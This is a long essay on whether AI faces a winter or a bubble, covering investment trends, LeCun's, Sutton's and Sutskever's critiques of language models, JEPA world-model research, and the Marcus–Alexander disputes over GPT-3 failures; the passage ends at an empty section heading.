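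The press made his remarks sound gloomier. Pesenti told Wired that the field was about to "hit the wall", and Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* presented this as a sign that AI in its current form was reaching its maximum capacity, at least for a while. Pesenti had described a limit on how fast budgets could grow, which does not imply a limit on what deep learning can do. He was right that tenfold growth could not last. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that training computation for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, still fast enough to change what the models could do.

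The World Economic Forum's *10 expert predictions for the next decade in Chinese AI* (2019) mentioned "whispers" of an AI winter in China, where venture capital had pulled back. In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers* quoted Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University on a "general feeling of plateau", while Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". Yoshua Bengio told the BBC that companies with an interest in doing so had somewhat overhyped AI during the 2010s, but DeepMind's head of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said researchers were "only just scratching the surface".

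In *AI and Its New Winter*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2020) treated a new AI winter as a fact. He described an AI winter as the stage at which technologists, businesses and the media come to terms with what AI can and cannot do. Investors become choosier, and journalists move on to another subject. He blamed the cycle on commentators who had described AI either as a cure for everything or as a superintelligence that would dominate humanity. He thought both stories distracted people from real but duller risks, such as the manipulation of everyday choices and pressure on privacy.

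Floridi feared that the backlash in a winter would go too far and that people would throw out useful tools along with the illusions. He wrote that people should treat AI as "a normal technology" and ask whether a given system replaces an older solution, as the car replaced the carriage, adds a variant, as the motorcycle did to the bicycle, or complements it, as the smartwatch does the ordinary watch. They should also ask whether the necessary skills, data and business models exist. These questions are useful whether or not funding falls. By his mild definition, a winter could come even while investment was growing, if investors had become more careful.

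### The reply that AI was already earning money

Ng, whose tweets Piekniewski had counted, disagreed on commercial grounds. In *Artificial intelligence* (Jewell, 2019), an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization's magazine, he said that the most lucrative use of deep learning was probably predicting whether a person would click on an advertisement, and that large online platforms were creating "enormous economic value" with it. He had already said in VentureBeat's *AI predictions for 2019* that he expected the next wave of value to come from manufacturers, farm equipment makers and health care companies.

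*AI Winter Sets In* (2019), published in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, described how a winter might start. Large AI companies would report disappointing earnings, press coverage would turn hostile, and failures in areas such as driving would discredit the whole field. But the article reported little sign of this. AI was bringing in significant revenue that could pay for further investment, and research depended less than ever on government grants, which officials had cut in the 1970s.

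Ng had an interest in the outcome, since he ran an AI education company and another that helped businesses adopt AI, but he identified an important difference from 1987. An advertising system that predicts clicks better pays for itself every day, even if nobody ever builds a machine with general intelligence. Facebook provides a similar example. Pesenti expected progress to slow, but he also explained why the company would keep paying for it. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, reported that Pesenti did not believe in AGI and thought it a bad term, yet could name four products of Facebook's research laboratory that had made a large commercial difference: the programming tool PyTorch, a system for recognizing objects in pictures, automatic translation, and a language model that helped remove hate speech and bullying.

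This reasoning applied better to useful products than to laboratories pursuing general intelligence. DeepMind lost $571 million in 2018 on revenue of $125 million, after losing $366 million the year before, according to *The New AI Hype*. The Batch acknowledged that some observers saw these losses as the start of a wider loss of confidence. In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million, but its income came from other companies owned by its parent, Alphabet. The accounts are therefore better evidence of Alphabet's willingness to pay than of demand from outside customers.

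### Investment since 2018

Piekniewski did not say how large a decline would count as a winter, so his forecast cannot be tested without adding a threshold. In March 2023 Erich Grunewald proposed one in *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI, because he thought a loss of excitement without a loss of funding should not count. He gave this a 5 per cent chance of happening by 2030. He was responding to William Eden, who had forecast a winter because he thought AI systems were unreliable, hard to interpret, unlikely to improve much on available hardware and perhaps unprofitable.

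Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, shows no such fall. Venture investment in AI start-ups had risen by more than 70 per cent in 2018, to $9.3 billion, according to a study by PricewaterhouseCoopers and CB Insights that The Batch cited. The AI Index, which counts private investment more broadly and worldwide, recorded growth of only 5.7 per cent in 2019 and 9.3 per cent in 2020, so the warnings of those years coincided with slow growth. Private investment then more than doubled in 2021 and fell by 26.7 per cent in 2022, to $91.9 billion, the first yearly decline in a decade. Rising interest rates were reducing venture investment in start-ups of every kind at the time, so the drop is poor evidence that investors had lost faith in AI in particular. Private investment fell again in 2023, but by less, and the two declines together came to much less than half. In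 2024 it grew by 44.5 per cent.

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, three months after Floridi's paper appeared, and it undermined the technical case for a winter. GPT-3 was even larger than the network Piekniewski had asked about. Nobody can say whether it was a thousand times as capable as AlexNet, because the two did different things. But GPT-3 could translate, summarize and answer questions without separate training for each task, and OpenAI had achieved this mainly by training a larger model on more text. Piekniewski's doubts about the benefits of more computation had been reasonable for image classification but did not apply to language.

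Talk of an AI winter continued after GPT-3. In *Digesting 2022*, Loukides (2023) wrote that many people were discussing one at the start of 2022 and that anxiety about funding lasted all year. He also wrote that ChatGPT, released that November, made GPT-3 usable in ways people had not imagined. The Batch's *Hopes for 2023* (2022) declared that the feared winter had "melted into a garden of innovations". Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The AI Index found that investment in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, grew almost eightfold that year to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole declined. Investors had shifted money towards one branch of AI rather than simply regaining confidence in the whole field.

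Piekniewski was right that the driverless car companies had promised too much too soon and that image classifiers were gaining little from more computation, but he was wrong to expect these disappointments to spread to the rest of the field.

### From winter to bubble

By 2025 the fear was that investors had put too much money into AI, and few people claimed that they were losing interest. Bengio told The Guardian in January 2026 that there was a "clear possibility" that AI would hit a wall, meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly, and that a financial crash could follow (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). Bengio was describing a possibility, whereas Piekniewski was nearly certain.

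Far more money is at stake than in 2018. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. Much of this is for data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon and Alphabet raised their planned spending again in July.

The revenue of the two leading independent laboratories is growing fast too, but some of the figures are better sourced than others. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Annualized revenue is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a growing company has earned over the past year. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's figure had passed $40 billion. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring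 revenue nears $70B*, put it much higher at the end of September, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July.

If the highest of these reports are right, the two laboratories together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is crude, because the four also use data centres for search, advertising and other cloud customers, and because data centres last for years. If $725 billion of equipment lasted five years on average, it would cost $145 billion a year before electricity and staff, and another year of spending at the same level would double that. The investments therefore make sense only if revenue from AI continues to grow quickly, either at the laboratories or at the companies that own the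 data centres.

Share prices and valuations already reflect expectations of such growth. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The new valuation would be 20 times OpenAI's annualized revenue if Axios's figure is correct, or 35 times if revenue is closer to $40 billion.

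Critics also point to circular financing, in which suppliers invest in the companies that buy from them. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the maker's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the laboratory, though no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors take the sales as proof of demand, the share prices of both companies may rise, making it easier to raise money for the next deal.

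Such deals can be sound business. The laboratory gets equipment it could not otherwise afford, and the supplier shares in the profits if customers arrive. If they do not, the supplier loses its investment and one of its largest buyers at the same time. In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent their customers money to buy equipment, and suffered heavy losses when many of those customers failed. Judging how much demand is real requires knowing how much of the laboratories' revenue comes from customers who are not also their suppliers or investors. Subscriptions and business contracts suggest that a lot of it does, but the companies do not publish enough to calculate the share.

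### Senator's comparison with the expert systems boom

In a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Ted Senator compares today's AI boom with that of the 1980s. He asks what usually happens to an AI technology once people understand its strengths and weaknesses, and sets aside whether language models can reason or will lead to AGI.

He tracked the rise and fall of expert systems partly by counting paper titles. At the first AAAI conference, in 1980, eight titles mentioned experts or expert systems. In 1989 the association created a separate conference for AI applications already in use, and six of its 30 papers that year had "expert" in the title. In 1995 only one of 17 did, and the term no longer appeared in titles at the main conference. These counts are much smaller than those he found for language models, but AAAI conferences were also far smaller in the 1980s. Applications lag behind research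 this time as well. In 2025 the applications conference had its first reports of language models in actual use, in four of its nine papers on deployed systems.

Senator saw other similarities between the two booms. In both, proponents promised to capture human knowledge in a machine, the systems needed special hardware, and excitement ran ahead of careful analysis. Expert systems often solved only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illnesses, for example, did little for doctors because they spend little of their time on diagnosis. Companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", which were expert systems without the expert knowledge. Acquiring that knowledge was the expensive part, and the companies discovered that customers wanted finished products for their own industry.

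Today's AI boom differs considerably from the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. Engineers had to write down the knowledge in an expert system, whereas a language model extracts its knowledge from text. That knowledge is broader and much cheaper to collect, but nobody has checked it, and it is hard to inspect once it is spread over billions of weights. Small firms made Lisp machines mainly for research laboratories, while Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is one of the world's most valuable companies, and its chips work alongside ordinary computing equipment. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion that companies invested in 1985 with the AI Index's figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024, which also includes mergers and share offerings. Larger and richer backers can absorb bigger losses, but more money is also at risk.

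Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end:

- Disillusionment follows when a technology fails to meet inflated expectations. Funding dries up, companies cancel pilot projects and researchers avoid the term "AI". He thinks this is what happened to expert systems.
- Realism means that the bubble deflates slowly. People learn what the technology is good for and use it as one component of larger systems.
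- Explosion means that the boom was justified and the technology transforms the world, as the internet did.

He hopes for realism and considers it the most likely outcome, but does not rule out an explosion. He also describes a path to disillusionment that Piekniewski did not consider. Companies racing to be first might release a system without understanding its risks, and a disaster that killed many people or cost a great deal of money could lead to heavy-handed regulation and the loss of funding. Investors would then abandon AI because it was dangerous, even if it worked.

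### What a market crash would prove

Senator's own example of an explosion shows that these endings can overlap. He says the internet transformed the world "with growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s". Those pains included a crash in which the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Many internet companies closed, but the number of people online kept rising. Investors were right that the internet was important, but they misjudged which companies would profit and how soon.

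A crash in AI shares would likewise show that investors had paid too much for expected profits. The cause of the crash would determine whether it also showed that the technology had failed. If businesses cancelled their subscriptions because the systems made too many mistakes, critics such as Marcus could fairly cite the crash as support. But share prices could also collapse because interest rates rose, or because competitors offered equally good models for much less. Cheaper competition destroyed the market for Lisp machines, and it would hurt the laboratories' investors while benefiting almost everyone who uses the models.

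A crash could also slow progress even if deep learning had not reached a ceiling, because laboratories that spend more than they earn need outside money to train larger models. The slowdown could then be mistaken for a technical limit. Bengio described the reverse, in which investors react to a technical obstacle. One could distinguish the two cases by checking whether new models had stopped improving before the money ran out, and whether customers kept using the existing models afterwards.

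Ng's 2019 reply also applies differently in these conditions, because dependence on private money protected AI research from government cuts but exposes it to swings in the stock market. The largest companies could keep funding research from their advertising and cloud businesses after a crash, but a laboratory that relies on new investors would have more trouble.

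## The argument that language models are the wrong kind of neural network

Some of the best-known critics of large language models helped create the methods behind them. Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Ilya Sutskever created AlexNet with two colleagues and co-founded OpenAI. All three still want machines to learn from data or experience, and unlike Marcus they do not propose adding symbolic rules. But they doubt that larger language models will reach general intelligence, by which they mean roughly the ability of a person or an animal to learn and act in the world. Each has founded a company to look for another approach.

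### What text leaves out

LeCun accepts that language models are useful, handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He objects that text contains little of what a child learns by watching the world. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said such models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, Alliancy (2026) reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*.

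In his talks, LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the roughly two million optic nerve fibres carries one byte a second, the child's brain has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each has received about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this estimate, the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes alone than the model has from a large part of all public text.

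Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. Children who are blind from birth receive far fewer bytes and still grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun replies that the repetition in what we see is useful, because a learner can only find patterns in data that contains them. The comparison makes it plausible that text alone is an inefficient way to learn how objects move, but it doesn't show that a network trained on text can't learn this. Developers also now train many language models on pictures.

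### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's other argument, which he has made in talks since 2023, concerns the way language models write. A model produces one token, adds it to its input and then produces the next. Suppose each step has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n steps stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.01, each step is right 99 per cent of the time. An answer of 100 steps is then entirely correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that longer answers must go wrong and that no amount of training would fix the problem without a major redesign.

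The arithmetic is right, but it relies on errors being independent and final. Errors may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may make many mistakes in that answer and none in others. If 20 per cent of the steps are wrong in one answer out of 20, and every step is right in the rest, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 95 per cent of the answers contain no error, however long they are.

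Errors are not final either, because the model receives its own earlier text as input and can write that a step was wrong. Suppose it catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes and never spoils a correct step. The formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

With the same 1 per cent error rate over 500 steps, catching half the errors raises the probability of success from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and catching nine in ten raises it to about 61 per cent.

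Language models have become better at correcting their own mistakes. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside help often changed right answers to wrong ones. But in September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, became more accurate on competition mathematics the longer it spent reasoning. If every extra step only added a risk of error, accuracy would have fallen. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded for correct final answers had begun to go back over its earlier steps without being given examples of doing so.

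LeCun's formula therefore does not prove that long answers must go wrong, but it is still useful for estimating how reliable each step must be. To finish a 500-step task half the time, a system must keep its uncorrected error rate to about 0.14 per cent per step. Checking helps less when a mistake leaves no trace in the text, or when a step is irreversible, such as sending a payment.

### Predicting descriptions of the world

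LeCun wants to replace next-word prediction with what he calls a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop and what a given action would change. Such a network cannot handle video the way a language model handles text. A language model can give a probability to each token in its limited vocabulary, but there is no manageable list of possible next frames. In a film of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so a network that must predict each pixel either wastes its capacity on the leaves or produces a blur. In a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), similarly argues that models that generate the data itself have been very successful with language but do not work well with sensor data, much of which is unpredictable.

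His answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. One network, the encoder f, turns an observation x, such as a video frame, into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. It does the same with a later observation y. Another network, the predictor g, receives the description f(x) and an action a, and estimates the description f(y). Training reduces

‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖² + Ω(f).

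The squared distance measures how far the predicted description is from the actual one. Because the encoder can omit the leaves from its description, the predictor is not penalized for failing to predict them. Without Ω, training could settle on an encoder that gives every frame the same description, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Ω penalizes this collapse, for example by pushing the descriptions of different frames to spread out evenly in all directions.

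Meta's *V-JEPA* (2024), a version of JEPA that learned from video, appeared while LeCun was still the company's chief AI scientist. According to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*, JEPAs have been "notoriously fragile" to train, but LeCun's team published a method called LeWorldModel that might make them more stable.

To plan with a JEPA, a robot's software encodes a picture of the goal, tries out sequences of actions in the predictor, and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. *RoboJEPA* (2026) plans this way and uses each prediction to make the next, so LeCun's alternative can accumulate errors too. A robot can correct some of them by looking again after a few movements, just as a reasoning model can correct some of its errors by rereading its text.

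### What LeCun's company has shown so far

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. He aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his startup, AMI, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it was three months old. Its results so far are research papers.

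In October 2026 *H-JEPA* (2026) proposed planning over longer periods by stacking several world models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below and passes it a subgoal. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which tries to reduce the computation this planning requires, one step at the bottom level covers five movements of the robot. A step at the third level therefore covers 20, so a route of 100 movements takes five predictions at that level instead of 20 at the bottom. Planning at several levels adds computation, because at each level the planner starts with 25 to 800 candidate sequences of actions and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds.

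French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reported that using three levels in H-JEPA raised the success rate from 18 to 73 per cent on a test in which a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. But the H-JEPA researchers did not match training computation across models with different numbers of levels, so some of the differences may come from extra training.

*RoboJEPA*, which French Tech Journal counts among AMI's work, used data from several kinds of real robot and a predictor with 8 billion weights. The researchers claim to have found the first scaling law for such models, which would give the company a reason to build larger ones. French Tech Journal expected others to try to replicate the result soon.

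Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared JEPAs directly with language models. They tested whether networks that learn from text represent the world in the same way as networks that learn from pictures. Using captioned pictures, they measured how often the captions that a text network placed close together belonged to pictures that an image network also placed close together. A score of 1 would mean that the two networks always had the same ten nearest neighbours. Their text JEPA, which had 109 million weights and learned from pairs of texts about the same image, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger and trained on over a hundred times as much text, scored 0.154.

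Balestriero and LeCun explain the result mathematically. They prove that, under idealized conditions, networks trained on pairs of observations of the same scene learn the same description of it, up to a rotation, whether the observations are pictures or text. A language model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share the author's wording as well as the subject, so part of what it learns has no counterpart in a picture. This is good evidence that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to make a text network agree with an image network. Agreement is a narrow test, though, and even at the winning score, fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. The small JEPA cannot do most of what people use a language model for, and the proof does not cover the action-predicting models that LeCun wants for planning.

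AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and it disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. Published work shows that JEPAs can guide robots in limited tasks, but not yet that they can acquire the broad knowledge language models already have, so LeCun's case still depends mainly on his arguments against language models.

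### Sutton's objection about goals and experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, objects to how language models learn. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that the models mimic people and can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen in the world. The two disagree at length in the transcript, Patel's *Richard Sutton*.

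Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that predicting the next word is not a goal because it changes nothing outside the system. In his view, without a goal nothing makes one answer better than another, so a language model gets no signal during ordinary use that it was wrong. A reinforcement learner receives that signal through rewards or failed predictions.

He explained how this works when the reward is distant, as in chess. The program keeps an estimate V of its chance of winning. After each move it calculates

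δ = r + V(new position) − V(old position),

where r is any reward received immediately. If capturing a piece raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, δ is 0.1, and the program becomes more likely to make that kind of move again, long before the game ends. This is called temporal difference learning. Sutton would combine it with a way of representing the current situation, a rule for choosing actions and a model of what those actions cause. The program would keep updating all of these for as long as it runs. He thinks it must, because no training set could anticipate every employer, colleague or street that a system will meet.

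Patel replied that reinforcement learning on top of a language model already provides a goal. Models trained to solve mathematical problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they sometimes abandon a wrong approach halfway through an answer. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, but the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His claim that language models lack goals applies better to pre-training than to reasoning models, which developers reward for success.

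Sutton's point about learning after training is stronger. A language model can use what a person told it earlier in a conversation, but its weights stay the same, and the next conversation starts without that information unless software has stored it as notes. His complaint applies to LeCun's designs too. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, observe that developers usually freeze world models after training and that planning can then fail when conditions change. They propose a model that adapts during use.

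Sutton also argued that nothing in the training procedure makes a network generalize well, and that researchers adjust their designs until one does. Patel pointed out that programming tasks have many acceptable solutions and that models increasingly choose the ones programmers like. Sutton credited this kind of progress to people. His claim is hard to test because any improvement in generalization can be attributed to the researchers.

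Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimated that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed aim to build a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning and uses 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain.

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

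Sutskever is the least hostile of the three to language models. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, companies had a recipe for turning money into better models with little risk. He expected another age of research to follow, in which computers would be much larger but new ideas would again decide who made progress.

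He predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what the models can do. His main evidence was the gap between the models' test scores and their practical usefulness. A model may do extremely well on difficult programming tests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less general ability than a talented student who practises for 100. He thought a system that learns as well as a human might be 5 to 20 years away.

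After the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He did not say what it was. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised about $3 billion and publishes almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders can't judge whether it has found the missing part. He also has a commercial interest in the idea that research matters more than budget size.

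### The reply that new methods may come soon

Even if these critics are right, general intelligence may not be far away. Scott Alexander argued along these lines in "New Paradigms Won't Save You" (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A commenter there wrote that the laboratories are content to scale for now, but if scaling stops working they can all switch to intensive research at once, and will find a new method if one exists.

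A new method would probably also run on the equipment that companies are now buying. The predictor in H-JEPA, for instance, is a transformer. A company that switched from language models to this design would need new data and software, but it could keep its data centres. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced less than two years after ChatGPT, are a precedent because they spread through the industry without a new kind of chip. Investment in language models could therefore shorten the time between a discovery and its large-scale use.

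This reply explains how fast a discovery would spread better than it explains how soon someone will make one. After 1969, researchers waited more than a decade for a practical way to train networks with several layers. Sutton has worked on learning from experience for over 40 years. More money and more researchers make a discovery more likely, but its timing remains unpredictable.

Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about continual learning. Some cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks developers cannot turn a system that learned by imitation into one that truly keeps learning. Another suspected that the obstacle was mostly economic, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and what that copy had learned would be lost whenever the developer released a better version. If that reader is right, laboratories could add continual learning to language models once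 it became worth the cost, and meeting Sutton's objection would not require starting again.

### Common ground with the other positions

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever agree with Marcus that current systems generalize too poorly and that more scaling will not be enough. LeCun's call for systems that model the effects of actions also resembles Pearl's. But the three disagree with Marcus about the remedy. Sutton told Patel that general methods such as learning and search had "totally won" against methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, a view he set out in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

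Their argument gives some support to fears of a bubble, because laboratories that rely entirely on language models could lose to a company with a better method. It gives much less support to forecasts of a general AI winter, since investors put a billion dollars into AMI expecting another kind of AI to succeed.

They also agree with the optimists that neural networks can eventually match human intelligence, and Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years overlaps with many optimistic forecasts. They disagree with the optimists about whether today's language models are the foundation for such a system. LeCun thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity, so he rejects the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. People can doubt language models without sharing LeCun's view of the danger. Sutskever, for example, founded a company devoted to safe superintelligence.

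## The argument that the critics overstate their case

Defenders of deep learning mostly accept that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, but they think the critics exaggerate too, by treating the faults of one generation of systems as limits of the method. They argue that earlier limits did not last, and that an obstacle to one way of building systems may not block others. They also argue that critics publish striking failures without saying how common they are, and that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Many also hold a theory about why deep learning keeps improving, best known from Richard Sutton, although he now doubts that language models lead to general intelligence.

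### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, wrote that 70 years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. He argued that researchers usually work as if the computation available to them will stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake handcrafted ones.

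Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* lists the main cases in Sutton's essay as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. Sutton's second lesson, which the notes in *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduce, is almost the opposite of what Marcus wants. Sutton thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop building in simple ideas of space, objects or symmetry, and build only methods that can discover such things.

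The historical cases are less one-sided than Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" suggests. Sutton counts search as a general method, while Marcus counts it as symbol manipulation, so both can cite AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks, as support. The weight sharing in convolutional networks is also a human idea about images. Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective gives no time frame, so a handcrafted method could stay ahead for decades without contradicting him.

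In 2020, the year of GPT-3, the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern Branwen set out the scaling hypothesis in an essay. He argued that once researchers have a network design that keeps benefiting from more data and computation, they can train larger and larger versions, and more intelligent behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it. This would happen because predicting varied text well requires learning about the things the text describes. To complete "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", for example, a network needs to have learned that Mykonos is in Greece. Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, describes the hypothesis more modestly, as the view that larger but not fundamentally different models will fix most of today's errors.

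In November 2020 Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything", and Marcus quoted the remark in Nautilus as an example of hype. In the same interview, however, Hinton said that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs as well as a massive increase in scale. He was predicting that neural networks in general would succeed, and he did not claim that GPT-3 only needed to be made larger.

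In a November 2024 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained why he expected further gains. He said that since working on speech recognition in 2014, he had repeatedly seen larger networks do better with more data and longer training. He suggested that language contains patterns ranging from common ones such as grammar to rare and subtle ones, and that larger networks capture more of the rare ones. He admitted that this was an after-the-fact explanation, not proof. He also recalled people saying that networks would master syntax but never meaning, and sentences but never paragraphs.

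### Retrying the questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

Scott Alexander turned this kind of experience into an argument in June 2022. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* described a recurring cycle. A company releases an impressive system. Someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks require true intelligence. A larger system of the same kind then succeeds at them, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

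Alexander tested this on Marcus's own examples. In January 2020 Marcus had published sentences that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, completed absurdly. One completion gave five as the total of two trophies and one more, and another had a person from Mykonos speaking fluent Creole. Alexander gave nine of these sentences to the newest version of GPT-3, which completed those two correctly, with three trophies and Greek. He scored it between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had taught the system Marcus's exact examples, and saw no sign that it had.

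Some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the questions. The system completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans don't tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he changed the sentence to be about the first language of someone from Trenton, the system chose English.

GPT-2 had already given the right language for famous places such as Athens, so on this question the larger system improved an ability that the smaller one already had. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* had predicted this, arguing that scaling made existing abilities more robust but added no fundamentally new ones. On that view, models can keep making fewer mistakes while the limit on what they can do stays the same.

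In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a new set of GPT-3's failures in MIT Technology Review. One was the story of the fatal cranberry and grape juice. In another, GPT-3 proposed sawing a door in half to get a wide dining table through the doorway. When Alexander retried the prompts on the newer version, it had the drinker take a sip to check whether the grape juice had ruined the taste, and it removed the table's legs. Alexander counted four clear successes in six prompts. He gave half a point for a fifth, in which a lawyer with stained trousers considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and the system let him wear it but suggested that he apologize.

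Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander's method favoured finding improvement. He retried only questions that the old version had got wrong, so he could not find any that the new version had started to get wrong. Chance also matters, because these systems choose their words partly at random. If a system has an even chance of answering each question correctly and never improves, someone who retries six of its failures will see at least four successes about a third of the time.

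Davis and Marcus therefore reran their whole set. In 2020 GPT-3 had passed 71 of 157 tests (45 per cent), with 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. The 2022 version passed 40 of 80 (50 per cent), with 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. Chance could easily produce a difference of five percentage points between samples this small. The new version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but it made some new mistakes. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, it answered five. The old version had correctly answered seven.

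Davis and Marcus graded strictly. In the juice story, the system replied that the drink would not taste great but would probably be fine, and they marked this as flawed. They failed an otherwise sensible answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking for a fork. A more generous grader would have found more successes in both years, and perhaps a larger improvement, since Davis and Marcus observed that the errors had become subtler.

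GPT-4, released in March 2023, did much better than GPT-3. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it correctly answered all 15 questions from Alexander's essay. Readers suspected that the questions had been in its training data. One reader rephrased a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another observed that the essays available online contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so a system that only copied would have learned to repeat those. But two rephrased questions are weak evidence, and OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on. Marcus complained that without this information nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures.

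This case strongly supports Alexander's claim that particular failures do not last, although models took about two and a half years to solve the GPT-3 set and he had said a year or two. It is weaker evidence about the underlying abilities. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had risen for any given example. But he said that the general problems mattered, such as poor physical, social and biological reasoning, and that he and Davis could still find new instances of them. He also complained that OpenAI had never given them proper access to GPT-3, so they had to borrow it and could try only about 150 examples.

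### Single failures and failure rates

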